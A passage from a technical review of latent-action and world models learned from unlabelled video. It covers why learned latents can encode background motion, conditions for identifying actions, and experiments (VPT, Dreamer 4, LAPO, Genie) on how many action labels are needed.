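The inverse model computes z = Co + Do′, and the forward model predicts ô′ = Ao + Bz, where A, B, C and D are matrices that training adjusts. Substituting these into the prediction error gives

o′ − ô′ = (I − A − BC − BD)o + (I − BD)(q + e)

If the current observation o is uncorrelated with q + e, the average squared error is the sum of the errors from the two terms. Training can set A so that the first term vanishes, which leaves

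E‖(I − BD)(q + e)‖²

The matrix BD can preserve only as many directions of change as z has dimensions. Choosing those directions to minimise the squared error is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data varies most. The latent-action model therefore performs PCA on q + e, and nothing in the calculation favours q over e.

Suppose the picture changes only through the arm's motion, which has variance 1, and the background's motion, which has variance 4, and z holds a single number. Encoding the arm leaves the background unexplained, with an error of 4, while encoding the background leaves an error of only 1. Training therefore makes z encode the background, and z contains nothing about the action. If the background's variance is 0.25 instead, encoding the arm leaves the smaller error, 0.25 rather than 1, so z encodes the arm perfectly without any labels.

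Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 128-dimensional observations and 8-dimensional actions. Background motion with variance 0.25 did little harm as long as the latent had the same number of dimensions as the action. With variance 4, the latent encoded the background motion first, and no latent size kept it out.

The variance along a single direction determines what the latent captures, so coordinated changes do far more harm than scattered ones. Suppose an arm's movement changes 1,000 pixels by 10 grey levels each, for a total squared change of 100,000. If a lamp dims slightly and changes 50,000 pixels together by only 2 levels each, the total is 200,000 in one direction, and the latent captures the lamp instead of the arm. If the same 50,000 pixels flickered independently by 2 levels, no direction would gain a variance of more than 4, and the arm would still dominate.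 Independent noise raises the variance in every direction equally, so it does not change their ranking.

### Predictable experts and scene-dependent codes

The calculation changes when the action is predictable from the current frame, as it often is in recordings of experts. The forward model can then predict the expected part of the movement from o, and the latent needs to encode only the remainder. If the frame predicts 90 per cent of the arm's variance in the example, the remainder has variance 0.1. A background with variance 0.25, which was harmless before, now varies more than the remainder, so the latent encodes the background instead.

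Zhang and colleagues found in simulations that the latent contained less information about the action as the recorded policy became more predictable. If the expert is completely predictable, the forward model can learn to show the expert's next move regardless of the latent it receives.

Even without noise, the latent can also contain part of the current observation, because the forward model can subtract it again through A. The same leftward movement may then have different codes in a kitchen and in an office. Data augmentation prevents this by applying one random alteration, such as a crop, to both frames that enter the inverse model, and a different one to the forward model's input and target. A latent that contained part of the scene would then carry the wrong crop and hinder the forward model. Zhang and colleagues prove that training with this augmentation sets A = I and C = −D, so that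 z = D(q + e) depends only on the change between frames, which still includes the background's motion.

### How a changing background reaches the latent

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, combine the linear model with the exogenous block MDP. They prove that if the background noise has some variance in every direction, every latent that minimises the reconstruction error encodes some of that noise. This happens because the forward model receives the old background in the first frame but can get information about the new background only through z. The proof does not establish how large the contamination is. Zhang and colleagues' simulations suggest that the contamination is negligible when the noise is weak in every direction, as with camera grain.

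Lee and colleagues tested for this leakage in LAPA, a latent-action model for robot learning, using robot videos and copies edited to show a different model of arm. They gave the inverse model a first frame with the original arm and a second frame with the substitute arm, then gave the forward model the resulting latent and the first frame. The predicted frame resembled the substitute frame. Measured against the original video's next frame, its PSNR was 7.3 decibels lower than in normal reconstruction. Measured against the substitute frame, it was only 1.9 decibels lower than when the model reconstructed the substitute arm's own video. LAPA's latents can evidently carry the appearance of the next frame. But replacing one arm with another is a large change between frames, so the test probably exaggerates how much appearance the latents carry in ordinary video.

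The noise does not have to be measured in pixels. An image encoder can process each frame before the latent-action model receives it, and Lee and colleagues show that the average squared noise is then a product of two factors:

E‖e‖² = (probability that the background changes) × (average squared effect of a change on the encoder's output)

An engineer cannot control how often cars pass, but can choose the encoder. If the background changes in half of all steps and each change has a squared effect of 8, the noise has variance 4. An encoder that reduced the squared effect to 0.5, while leaving the arm's variance at 1, would lower the noise variance to 0.25, and the latent would then encode the arm instead of the background. This reasoning also supports using DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder whose output often emphasises objects over incidental detail.

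Lee and colleagues also analyse training on pairs of recordings that show the same movement against different backgrounds. The inverse model computes the latent from one recording, and the forward model uses it to predict the next frame of the other. Encoding a change therefore reduces the error only if the change is common to both recordings. In the two-dimensional example, the recordings share the arm's motion but have unrelated backgrounds, so the latent encodes the arm even if the background's variance is 4. Such pairs are easy to produce with several cameras in a laboratory but rare on the web. The latent would also still encode a car visible in both recordings.

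In a 4 × 4 grid world with nonlinear networks and noise that did not follow the additive model, both this remedy and training with action labels kept the latents consistent at every noise level. With plain reconstruction, the latents encoded more of the noise as the noise increased.

### Conditions for recovering the actions exactly

The linear model describes what training tends to encode, while identifiability theory concerns whether unlimited data would determine the actions at all. In *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, Lachapelle (2025) counts a coding as good only if each action gets the same code in every scene and different actions get different codes. Without the first condition, code 1 might mean "left" in one room and "right" in the next.

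Lachapelle proves that a latent-action model with discrete codes meets these requirements under four assumptions about the recordings:

- The next frame depends only on the current frame and the action, and changes gradually as the current frame changes.
- Two different actions in the same situation never have the same result.
- The situations in which people take a given action form one connected region, without gaps.
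- For any two actions, people sometimes take one and sometimes the other in the same situation.

The proof also assumes unlimited data, at least as many codes as actions, and a training penalty that discourages uncertain codes. Because the model's outputs must vary smoothly, the code for "left" cannot jump from 1 to 2 within a connected region, so it stays the same throughout. Where the expert sometimes takes "left" and sometimes "right", the two actions lead to different frames. A forward model that received one code for both could not predict those frames, so the actions must have different codes. The argument fails if the scene fully determines the expert's choice, because the forward model can then predict the next frame without the code. *World Action Verifier* (2026) reuses these conditions to recover an action from only the part of the state that the action affects.

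Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, proves that recordings of a single way of behaving do not, in general, identify the actions. For example, a video of a television that occasionally changes channel does not show whether the set is faulty or somebody off camera is using a remote control. This result is compatible with Lachapelle's theorem, which assumes a deterministic world. Under that assumption, if the same frame is followed by two different frames, the actions must have differed. Schur allows the world to be random, so the difference may be due to chance.

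Schur's solution is to film several people and record who appears in each video. If the channel changes more often for one viewer than for another on the same television, they must be acting differently. Each viewer's recordings contain the same action effects, mixed in proportions set by that viewer's behaviour policy.

Many sets of effects may fit these mixtures. Schur's method selects the set whose effects are least spread out. This set is provably the true one, except for the names of the actions, if the viewers' behaviour is "sufficiently scattered". The number of actions must also be known, there must be at least as many viewers as actions, and a viewer's identity must affect the next frame only through the viewer's behaviour.

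"Sufficiently scattered" is a demanding condition. With two actions, it requires that in every situation one viewer always presses the button and another never does. Suppose the remote always works, the channel never changes by itself, and three viewers press 10, 50 and 90 per cent of the time. The channel then changes at those rates. The least spread-out explanation fits these rates perfectly but is wrong. In that explanation, the remote works 90 per cent of the time, the channel changes by itself 10 per cent of the time, and the three viewers press never, half the time and always.

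In *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets*, Levine, Stone and Zhang (2025) use differences between people to avoid Misra and colleagues' lower bound. In the example of the lights, suppose one person toggles the controllable light a third of the time and another toggles it half the time. The 24 background lights flip at the same rate in both sets of videos, so a classifier trained to tell whose video it is can use only the controllable light. Levine and colleagues prove that the amount of video their method needs does not depend on the size of the background. However, the two people must behave differently in every state, and the signal weakens as their behaviour becomes more similar. So far, the method has been demonstrated only on a toy problem.

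In *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity*, Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) doubt that the true action is a sensible target for unlabelled learning. Different physical changes can look the same on camera, and the same physical change can have different causes, as when a door is opened by a person or by the wind. They propose that a model should summarise all the visible changes, and that labels should then be used to identify which of them were actions. Their system uses 32 labelled recordings for this, and they do not claim that its codes recover the true causes.

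### Why a few labels can be enough

In several of these problems, the learner is missing only a little information, but no amount of video can supply it. With 25 lights, the learner only has to find out which one the agent controls. Suppose the agent decides at random whether to toggle its light, and its actions are recorded for ten steps. Each step rules out about half of the remaining wrong lights, because a background light has an even chance of matching the action. After ten steps, the expected number of wrong lights that still fit is 24/1,024, or about 0.02. The number of labelled steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of lights.

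Lachapelle's theorem leads to a similar conclusion. If each code means the same thing in every scene, labels are needed only to build a short dictionary from codes to controls. With eight equally common actions, it takes about 22 random labelled examples on average to see every action at least once. If the meanings depended on the scene, the dictionary would need separate entries for different scenes.

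Labels used in training can also change what the latent encodes. Zhang and colleagues add a term that rewards the model for predicting the known actions from z. In the two-dimensional example with a strong background, switching z from the background to the arm raises the reconstruction error from 1 to 4 but lowers the action-prediction error from 1 to 0. The switch therefore reduces the total loss if action errors have more than three times the weight of reconstruction errors. In Zhang and colleagues' larger simulation, labelling 1 per cent of the data was enough for the model to learn the actions despite a background that had otherwise prevented it from doing so. Their proof covers only an artificial limit in which labelled data vastly outnumbers video, and it assumes that the noise does not overlap with the effects of actions.

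Adding labels after training may not help. If z has encoded only the background, it contains no information about the action, so no number of labels will make the action recoverable from z.

Lee and colleagues prove that predicting any target that is insensitive to the background makes the latents more consistent across backgrounds. Besides action labels, they suggest optical flow as a target. Optical flow is an estimate of how each part of the picture moves, and software can compute it without human labelling. It should help when lighting or texture changes, but it seems less suitable when cars pass or the camera shakes, because these also produce optical flow.

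The other way to use labels is to train an ordinary inverse model and use it to infer the actions in the video. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) argues that this takes fewer labels than imitating the expert directly when the inverse model is simpler or less random than the expert's policy. Baker and colleagues expected an inverse model to need fewer labels in Minecraft because it can use later frames. The advantage shrinks when several actions produce the same next frame.

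### Assumptions that internet video breaks

Games come close to meeting many of these conditions, but ordinary web video violates most of them.

| Assumption | Results that rely on it | How web video breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The frame reveals the agent's state | Misra and colleagues; Levine and colleagues | The force of a grip does not show |
| People's actions do not depend on the background | Misra and colleagues; Levine and colleagues; Lee and colleagues | Drivers brake for pedestrians |
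| Chance does not affect the result of an action | Lachapelle; Levine and colleagues; Lee and colleagues | A dropped glass may or may not break |
| Different actions have different visible results | Lachapelle; Schur | A locked door looks the same after a gentle push and a hard one |
| People act differently in the same situation | Lachapelle | Nearly everyone picks up a mug by the handle |
| People differ only in which actions they choose | Levine and colleagues; Schur | They also have different kitchens, cameras and hands |

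The violation in the last row is a problem for the two methods that compare people. The name of a video channel would be a convenient label for who is acting, but a classifier could identify the channel from the wallpaper in its videos, and would then treat the wallpaper as something the person controls.

The assumption that actions are independent of the background is also doubtful. Misra and colleagues defend it by pointing out that a game player is unlikely to turn left because leaves are moving. But drivers act in response to the moving things around them, and other drivers react in turn, so a model that discarded those things as noise would be useless for driving.

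Sometimes we need information about the robot, as well as the video, to determine what counts as an action. When a person wearing a camera turns to look at a shelf, the whole picture moves. This movement is an action worth learning for a humanoid robot that can turn its head, but a very large source of noise for an arm filmed by a fixed camera.

### Predictions for experiments

The theories predict that noise will make actions harder to recover, but not in proportion to how bad the video looks. Camera grain should have little effect, while a shaking camera or one large moving object should have a large effect. Recovery should get sharply worse around the point where the background's variance exceeds the action's. Beyond that point, more video of the same kind should not help.

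They also predict that latent actions will match real ones better when the recordings contain random or exploratory behaviour than when they contain only polished demonstrations. Methods that learn states by predicting the future are an exception. If the agent in the lights example toggles the light exactly half the time, the light's next state no longer depends on its present one, so forward modelling has no signal from which to learn the light's state.

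Finally, the first few labels should help far more than later ones. The gain should be largest when the background changes a lot, and larger when labels help train the latent actions than when they are only used afterwards to map latent actions to real ones. When the background changes little and behaviour is varied, labels should be needed for little more than matching latent actions to real ones. However, if an action is missing from the labelled set, its latent action may remain unidentified.

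## Experiments that vary the number of action labels

If labels serve mainly to match changes in the picture to controls, the first few hours of labels should help a great deal and later hours much less. Researchers have tested this mostly in Minecraft, where they can log every key press and then hide most of the log from the model. One way to use a small labelled set is pseudo-labelling, which trains an inverse dynamics model on that set and uses it to label the rest of the video. Another is to train one model on all the video and mark the actions as missing where nobody recorded them.

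### Labelling web video with an inverse model

For the 2022 VPT project, Baker and colleagues paid contractors $20 an hour to play Minecraft with software that recorded the screen, keys and mouse. They trained an inverse model on 1,962 hours of this play. On held-out contractor recordings, it identified key presses with 90.6 per cent accuracy and explained 97 per cent of the variance in mouse movement. The model then labelled about 70,000 hours of web video. A second network learned to imitate the players by predicting each inferred action from the frames up to that moment.

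The imitator learned to chop down trees and turn logs into planks, but it averaged only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Still, Baker and colleagues estimated that recording as much labelled play as there was web video would have cost millions of dollars.

The method depends on past actions being easier to infer than future ones are to predict. At a fork in a cave, an imitator must infer where the player wants to go, while an inverse model can use the frames that show the turn. In Minecraft, Baker and colleagues found the inverse model about a hundred times as data-efficient as an imitator trained on the same contractor gameplay.

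Video PreTraining tested how many labels its inverse model needed by training versions of it on increasing amounts of Minecraft play recorded by contractors. Each version labelled the same set of web clips, and a new imitator learned from each set of labels. The imitators crafted nothing unless the inverse model had at least 10 hours of labelled play, and they made crafting tables only when it had at least 50. Crafting improved quickly up to 100 hours and hardly at all after that. At the contractors' hourly rate, 100 hours cost about $2,000.

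Nobody can check the labels on the web video directly, because nobody recorded what those players pressed. Some evidence suggests that the web video differs from the contractor video. The imitator's error on web video fell throughout training, but its error on contractor play began to rise after 7 of the 30 passes through the data. Baker and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have played differently or that their recordings looked different. So the inverse model may be less accurate on web video than on contractor play, where its accuracy was 90.6 per cent.

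Labelling mistakes are also less harmful to an imitator than they would be to a world model. With unlimited video, an imitator trained on inferred actions learns the policy

π̂(a | h) = Σₒ′ p(o′ | h) · p̂(a | h, o′)

where p(o′ | h) is how often o′ follows h in the video and p̂(a | h, o′) is the inverse model's guess. If the guesses are correct, the sum equals the players' own policy. If they are not, *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* proves that the policy's error is at most the inverse model's average error, with both measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The policy's error can be smaller because mistakes may cancel in the sum.

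Suppose players at a junction turn left half the time, and the inverse model mislabels one in ten left turns and one in ten right turns. The imitator still learns to turn left half the time, but an action-conditioned world model trained on the same labels would show a right turn one time in ten when given the command "left".

Rare actions are even more vulnerable to labelling errors. Suppose players press a certain key in 1 per cent of frames, and the inverse model detects every press but also predicts one in 1 per cent of the other frames. Its accuracy on that key is 99 per cent, but about half the presses it predicts never happened. A world model trained on those predictions would learn that the key often does nothing. VPT trained only a policy, so its results do not measure how much such errors would harm a world model.

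### Training with some of the actions missing

The world model in Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent of Hafner and colleagues, can learn from labelled and unlabelled video together. At each step, the network receives a compressed version of the recent frames and a representation of the player's action. To form this representation, the model encodes the mouse movement and the keys separately, then adds the results to a learned embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. When the action is missing, the representation is the learned embedding alone. An unpressed key has its own encoding, so the network can distinguish it from a key whose state was not recorded.

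The network trains on unlabelled and labelled clips with the same objective. It learns ordinary video prediction from the unlabelled clips and action-conditioned prediction from the labelled ones. Both kinds of clip train the same weights, so the network can learn what a left turn looks like from unlabelled video and needs labels only to learn which mouse movement produces it.

This method avoids the false labels that an inverse model may produce, but the network cannot learn directly from an unlabelled clip what a particular command does. For example, if no labelled clip shows a player using a boat, the network may learn from unlabelled video how boats move but not which keys steer them.

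### Dreamer 4 with most of the labels hidden

Hafner and colleagues trained versions of this world model on the same 2,541 hours of VPT contractor play, with the actions visible for 0, 10, 100, 1,000 or all 2,541 hours. They then gave each version 320 frames of held-out play, had it generate the next 16 frames from the recorded actions, and compared the result with the real video. They reported PSNR and SSIM on a relative scale:

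relative score = (score − score with no actions) / (score with all actions − score with no actions)

On this scale, the model trained without actions scores 0 per cent, and the model trained with all the actions scores 100 per cent.

| Hours with actions | Share of the video | Relative PSNR | Relative SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | 4% | 85% | 100% |
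| 2,541 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Labels for the first ten hours therefore gave more than half the benefit of having every label. Ten labelled hours may be able to do better than this, because Hafner and colleagues took them in order from the start of the dataset, and hours chosen at random would have covered more players and worlds.

The relative scale does not show the absolute size of the benefit. If PSNR rose from 20 decibels without actions to 24 with all of them, a score of 53 per cent would mean 22.1 decibels. If it rose only from 20 to 20.4, the same score would mean 20.2 decibels, a gain that few viewers would notice. A score of 100 per cent means that, by this measure, the model did as well with 100 labelled hours as with all of them, though its predictions may still have been imperfect.

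The predictions also lasted only 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds at 20 frames per second. That is long enough to show the view turning but not much of what a player does with a tool or a crafting menu. Turning the view changes nearly every pixel, while placing a torch changes only a few. A model that had learned only to turn and walk could therefore score well on both measures. Scoring each type of action separately would show whether ten hours are enough for less common actions too.

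In their experiment with inverse models, Baker and colleagues also found little improvement beyond about 100 hours. But both experiments used the same game and controls, and recordings from the same contractors, so their agreement is weak evidence about how many hours another system would need. A robot arm with seven joints and a force-sensitive gripper might need far more.

Hafner and colleagues conclude that the world model gets most of its knowledge from unlabelled video. To measure that contribution directly, they would also need to train a model on the 100 labelled hours without the other 2,441 hours of video. Their experiment varies only the number of labels, so it shows how few are needed when matching video is plentiful.

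The unlabelled video matched the labelled video unusually closely, because it was also contractor play, with the actions hidden. Baker and colleagues' recording software kept the window size, brightness and field of view the same for every player, and the recordings contained no channel logos or players' faces. Hafner and colleagues divided the data into training and test sets by five-minute segments, so a test segment may come from the same player and world as a training segment. They leave training on general internet video to future work. Unlabelled video may help much less when it shows a different body. Gao and colleagues found that training a robot world model to predict unlabelled human video, before training it on robot data, brought only marginal benefits.

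### Labels from one part of the game, tested in another

Hafner and colleagues also tested whether a model could use actions in places it had seen only in unlabelled video. Most Minecraft play takes place in the Overworld, which has forests, deserts and oceans. Players can also reach the Nether, an underworld of lava and red blocks, and the End, which has yellow ground and black towers. The researchers trained a model on video from all three but gave it actions only for the Overworld. They assigned a five-minute recording to the Nether and End set if the player handled an item from either place. They excluded the long free-play recordings because players in those might have carried such items back to the Overworld.

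In the Nether and End, the model scored 76 per cent for PSNR and 80 per cent for SSIM, on a relative scale where 100 per cent is the score of a model trained with actions for all three places. The unlabelled video was essential, because an earlier model trained only on the Overworld generated poor video when it started from a Nether frame.

This is good evidence that the model did not learn a separate set of controls for each landscape. The mouse turns the view the same way in the Nether as in a forest, and the model applied what it had learned in the Overworld to the Nether. The test is less informative about actions whose effects differ between the two. For instance, a bed explodes when a player tries to sleep in it in the Nether, which the model could not learn from Overworld labels. Such events are too rare to affect an average image score much.

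The test also doesn't show that ten hours of labels would transfer equally well, because the model had action labels for the whole Overworld set. The closest equivalent for a robot would be labelled recordings from one kitchen and unlabelled recordings of the same robot in another. Transfer from a human hand to a gripper is a different problem, because the controls change as well as the surroundings.

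### Imitating labelled play without web video

Another result from Hafner and colleagues seems to count against pseudo-labelling. They trained a policy to imitate labelled contractor play directly, with no web video, as a baseline for the agent that Dreamer 4 trains inside its world model. They compared this baseline with a version of VPT's policy that VPT's developers had trained further on web video of the early game. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 hour-long episodes in which each policy obtained an item.

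| Item | VPT, web video with inferred actions | Direct imitation of labelled play |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 71.4 |
| Planks | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Stick | 52.6 | 62.4 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 63.8 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 33.8 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 8.8 |

VPT trained on about 70,000 hours of web video, as OpenAI confirms in its summary of the project. That is about 28 times as much as the contractor play. Hafner and colleagues give 270,000 hours, about 100 times as much, but that is the total before filtering, and the result is still striking at the lower ratio.

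However, the two policies differed in much more than their data:

- The direct imitator received images of 360 × 640 pixels, while VPT received 128 × 128. Crafting requires a player to drag small icons around a menu, so the extra detail may have helped a lot.
- The direct imitator learned only from sequences in which a contractor completed one of 20 useful tasks, such as making a crafting table. VPT learned from general play and then from clips that keywords had identified as early play.
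- The direct imitator used a newer training method in which the network predicts several future actions at once.

Baker and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion with their own contractor recordings. They trained some imitation models on up to 1,000 hours of labelled play and others on 5,000 hours or more of web video with inferred actions. The models began to make crafting tables only when trained on more than 5,000 hours. This comparison is also confounded, because the source of the video changed along with the amount, and the model trained on the most video had about seven times as many parameters as the rest.

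Hafner and colleagues' direct imitator had at most two and a half times as much labelled play as the largest contractor-only imitator in that experiment, yet it made crafting tables in 64 per cent of episodes. The extra hours seem unlikely to explain such a big improvement. The sharper images, the selection of useful sequences and the newer training method probably explain much of it.

Baker and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of recordings matters a great deal. When they further trained their policy, which had learned from web video, on recordings of contractors building houses, it made 213 times as many crafting tables as before. Further training on web video of the early game instead produced a 2.5-fold increase. But the house-building recordings had both true action labels and more relevant behaviour, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

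A fair test of pseudo-labels would train the same network twice on the same recordings, once with logged actions and once with inferred ones. The closest existing evidence comes from VPT, whose imitators stopped improving once the inverse model had 100 hours of labels, even though more labels made the inverse model more accurate. This suggests that labelling errors were not VPT's main weakness. But errors from differences between web video and contractor play might have remained, because more contractor play would not have corrected them.

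The two policies also relied on similar amounts of labelled play, because VPT's inverse model was trained on 1,962 hours of it. The comparison is therefore between two ways of using about 2,000 labelled hours. A laboratory with only 100 labelled hours is in a different position, because it can train a fairly accurate inverse model but has very little behaviour to imitate directly.

### Label budgets outside Minecraft

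Other studies also find that the first labels help most. *Olaf-World* (2026) starts with a world model trained on latent actions, which are codes for the change between frames, and adapts it to a new setting with 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 25 or 50 labelled videos. The largest set lasts about two hours. The model's accuracy in following commands rose most steeply across the smallest sets, while picture quality stayed about the same. This supports the idea that a pretrained model needs labels mainly to connect its predictions to the controls. With all 50 videos, training more of the network also improved accuracy, so the number of labels was not the only limit.

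*OpenNWM* (2026) varies the amount of unlabelled video instead of the number of action labels. Its developers trained four versions of a navigation world model on 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of their video and then gave each the same training with real actions. They tested predictions four seconds ahead on 500 clips from RECON, a dataset recorded by an outdoor robot. The error fell with each increase in video, but using four times as much lowered it by only 6.08 per cent. The error measure, DreamSim, estimates how different two images look to a person, so the result does not show that the model followed commands any better.

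Many robot studies use a single fixed number of action labels, so they cannot show how performance changes with that number. *World Guidance* (2026) has 1,920 hours of human manipulation video and uses action labels for 220 of them, or 11 per cent. Its policy learns to predict a compact description of the future from every clip, but learns to predict actions only from clips that have labels. *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026) trains a robot policy with 10 per cent of the available action labels but does not reduce its video, which includes more than 2,400 hours from real robots.

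*OneLA* (2026) is a world model for games, navigation, driving and robots. About 13 per cent of its training samples use native labels, the recorded controls of the game, car or robot. The rest use latent actions inferred from the video. Training drew on more labelled data than the 13 per cent figure suggests. Two-thirds of the samples came from four sources with recorded actions, and the developers chose to use those actions only a fifth of the time. They had also trained small networks beforehand on labelled recordings to translate each set of controls into latent actions, with a budget of 20,000 updates on 32 examples each.

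*OneLA* compares two ways to fill in the missing actions in unlabelled video, inferred latent actions and zeros, using the same data and training procedure for both. Using latent actions instead of zeros raised the world model's PSNR on driving video from 13.65 to 16.13 decibels. On a test with keyboard commands, it reduced the average error in the camera's rotation from 0.665 to 0.553 degrees.

This doesn't mean that latent actions would beat Dreamer 4's learned embedding. The model that inferred *OneLA*'s latent actions had also trained on pairs of identical frames, so a code near zero may already have meant no motion. If so, pairing zeros with moving video would give the world model contradictory examples. Dreamer 4 avoids this conflict by encoding a missing action differently from an action that does nothing.

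A world model can also supply pseudo-labels itself. In *Predicting Consequences and Reinforcing Navigation Policies with Latent World Models*, Wang, Gao and Shen (2026) take two frames from a video and treat the later one as a goal. Their world model predicts the outcomes of 64 candidate movements, and the one predicted to bring the robot closest to the goal becomes the label. A policy trained on these labels, and then improved by practice inside the world model, reached its goal 66.7 per cent of the time across six real-world scenarios, compared with 33.3 per cent for each of two policies trained by imitation. With so few scenarios, that difference is equivalent to success in two more of them.

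Wang, Gao and Shen describe the policy as needing no action annotations, which is true of its training video. But the world model had already learned from recordings with measured robot movements, and the 64 candidates also came from recorded movements. The study did not test how few action labels would have been enough to train the world model.

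## Latent-action models: how they work and what they achieved in games

A latent-action model needs action labels only when its developers link its codes to real controls. Researchers developed the method mostly on video games, where they could hide the player's inputs during training and later compare them with the codes.

### How to keep the code narrow

A code with no size limit would copy the next frame. A 64 × 64 colour image takes 98,304 bits, while a choice among eight buttons takes three, so designers can choose from a wide range of code sizes.

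One way to restrict the code is vector quantisation, which *Learning to Act without Actions* (Schmidt and Jiang, 2023) uses in a method called LAPO. The inverse model outputs a list of numbers, and the quantisation step replaces it with the closest entry in a learned table called the codebook. The forward model receives that entry instead of the original list. The replacement has no useful gradient, so training passes the forward model's error signal back to the inverse model as if the replacement had not happened.

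A codebook discards differences of degree between actions. If a character can move left at any speed but the codebook has one entry for moving left, a stroll and a sprint get the same code, and the forward model will predict something in between. How much detail is lost depends on the number of possible codes, which varies enormously among models described as "discrete". *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) allows eight codes in total. LAPO makes eight separate choices among 64 entries, which gives about 280 trillion possible codes, or 48 bits.

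A continuous code keeps gradations but needs a different restriction. In *AdaWorld* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the inverse model outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each of 32 numbers, and the computer draws the code z at random from that distribution. Training minimises

L = reconstruction error + β · KL(q(z | o, o′) ‖ p(z))

Here q is the distribution that the inverse model outputs for a pair of frames, and p is a fixed normal distribution with mean 0 and spread 1. For a single number, the KL divergence between them equals

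½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If the inverse model outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every pair of frames, the penalty is zero, but the code is pure noise. To send information, the model has to move the mean or reduce the spread. A fairly precise code, such as one with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, has a penalty of 3.8.

The constant β determines how much a message must lower the reconstruction error for training to keep it. Suppose a character moves left or right equally often. A code that always distinguishes the two has an average penalty of at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the distinction lowers the reconstruction error by 0.001, training will keep the distinction only if β is below about 0.0014.

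AdaWorld uses β = 0.0002 because the standard setting, β = 1, was too strict for the code to express varied movements. Lowering β further made different actions easier to tell apart, but the codes for the same action in different games overlapped less because they had begun to include information about the scene. These values do not transfer to other models, because the right β depends on how the designer scales the reconstruction error.

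LAPO gives direct evidence that a code can be too wide. Without vector quantisation, its forward model predicted the next frame much more accurately, but the policies built on its codes performed worse. Low prediction error is therefore a poor way to choose the width. Bruce and colleagues found that allowing more than eight codes helped somewhat but made the model harder for people and agents to play.

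Neither restriction keeps strong background motion out of the code.

### Linking codes to controls

A policy trained on latent actions outputs codes, so using it to control a robot or game character requires translating codes into controls. A world model requires the reverse translation, because its user supplies real controls but the network takes codes as input.

A small table is enough to translate eight discrete codes into real actions. Bruce and colleagues build it by running the inverse model on labelled recordings and listing the real actions that occurred with each code. If code 5 occurred 40 times and the player was jumping in 38 of those cases, the agent will usually jump when its policy outputs code 5. LAPO has too many codes for a table, so Schmidt and Jiang train a small network to translate them.

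AdaWorld translates in the other direction, from actions to codes. It encodes, for example, 100 labelled examples of "left", averages the codes, and uses the average as the world model's input for "left". For continuous controls such as a car's displacement, a small network learns to turn the control into a code. Training this network takes less than 30 seconds on one graphics processor. The whole world model can then be fine-tuned on the same examples.

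All these translations work best if a code means the same thing in every scene.

### From CLASP to LAPO

Latent actions predate large video models. CLASP (Rybkin, Pertsch and colleagues, 2018) used them for planning, and ILPO (Edwards and colleagues, 2019) used them for imitation. As Schmidt and Jiang describe it, ILPO has no inverse model. It tries every code, finds the one whose predicted frame is closest to the real frame, and trains the forward model only on that code. A code that starts out slightly better therefore gets all the training, and the others may never be used. Schmidt and Jiang reproduced ILPO's success on a single level of the game CoinRun, but it failed when they trained it on many levels.

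Menapace and colleagues introduced playable video generation in 2021. It let a user steer a generated video with a small set of learned actions, but each model covered only one narrow setting.

LAPO replaced ILPO's search over codes with an inverse model that infers the code from the real next frame. Schmidt and Jiang tested it on Procgen, a set of 16 simple games that generate new levels automatically. For each game, they used about 8 million frames of play by a trained expert agent, with the actions hidden. They trained the inverse and forward models on this video, used the inverse model to label it with codes, and then trained a policy to predict each code from the current frame.

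They tested this policy in two ways. In the first, the agent practised in the real game, where it could observe its own actions and rewards, and adjusted only the last layers of its network. After 4 million frames it matched the expert on average and beat it in 9 of the 16 games. An agent that learned from scratch reached only 44 per cent of the expert's score in the same number of frames.

In the second test, which allowed no practice, the translated policy needed fewer than 256 labelled transitions to match the agent that had learned from scratch for 4 million frames. Its score was still less than half the expert's. More labels helped, but performance levelled off below that of the agents that practised. Schmidt and Jiang think this is because the same code can stand for different actions in different situations. Lachapelle's conditions for recovering actions apply to a version of this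 method that also penalises uncertain codes.

Plots of the codes support that explanation. In games that show the whole level, such as Maze, the codes formed groups that closely matched the real actions. The groups were more fragmented in CoinRun, Jumper and Ninja, where the screen follows the character. Moving right in these games reveals new terrain, which the forward model cannot predict unless the code describes it, so the code for "right" also contains some information about the terrain ahead.

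LAPO's tests measured the policy's performance, not the forward model's accuracy as a simulator. They show that codes learned without labels can preserve an expert's decisions, which is necessary but not sufficient for a good latent-action world model.

### Genie

Bruce and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the forward model playable. They searched the web for videos of two-dimensional platform games, in which a character runs and jumps through a level, and found about 244,000 hours. Many clips contained menus or streamers' faces. The team spent about ten hours rating 10,000 videos, trained a classifier on the ratings, and used it to select about 30,000 hours. A small model trained on this eighth of the footage generated better video than one trained on all of it, with an FVD of 54.8 rather than 61.4.

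Genie consists of three networks:

- The tokenizer compresses the video, which has 160 × 90 pixels and ten frames per second, into tokens. Each token is one of 1,024 codes and represents a small patch of the picture.
- The latent-action model compares the frames so far with the next one and picks one of eight codes for the change. During training, a decoder tries to reconstruct the next frame from the earlier frames and the code.
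- The dynamics model receives the earlier tokens and the latent action, and predicts the tokens of the next frame. It begins with all of them missing and fills them in over 25 rounds.

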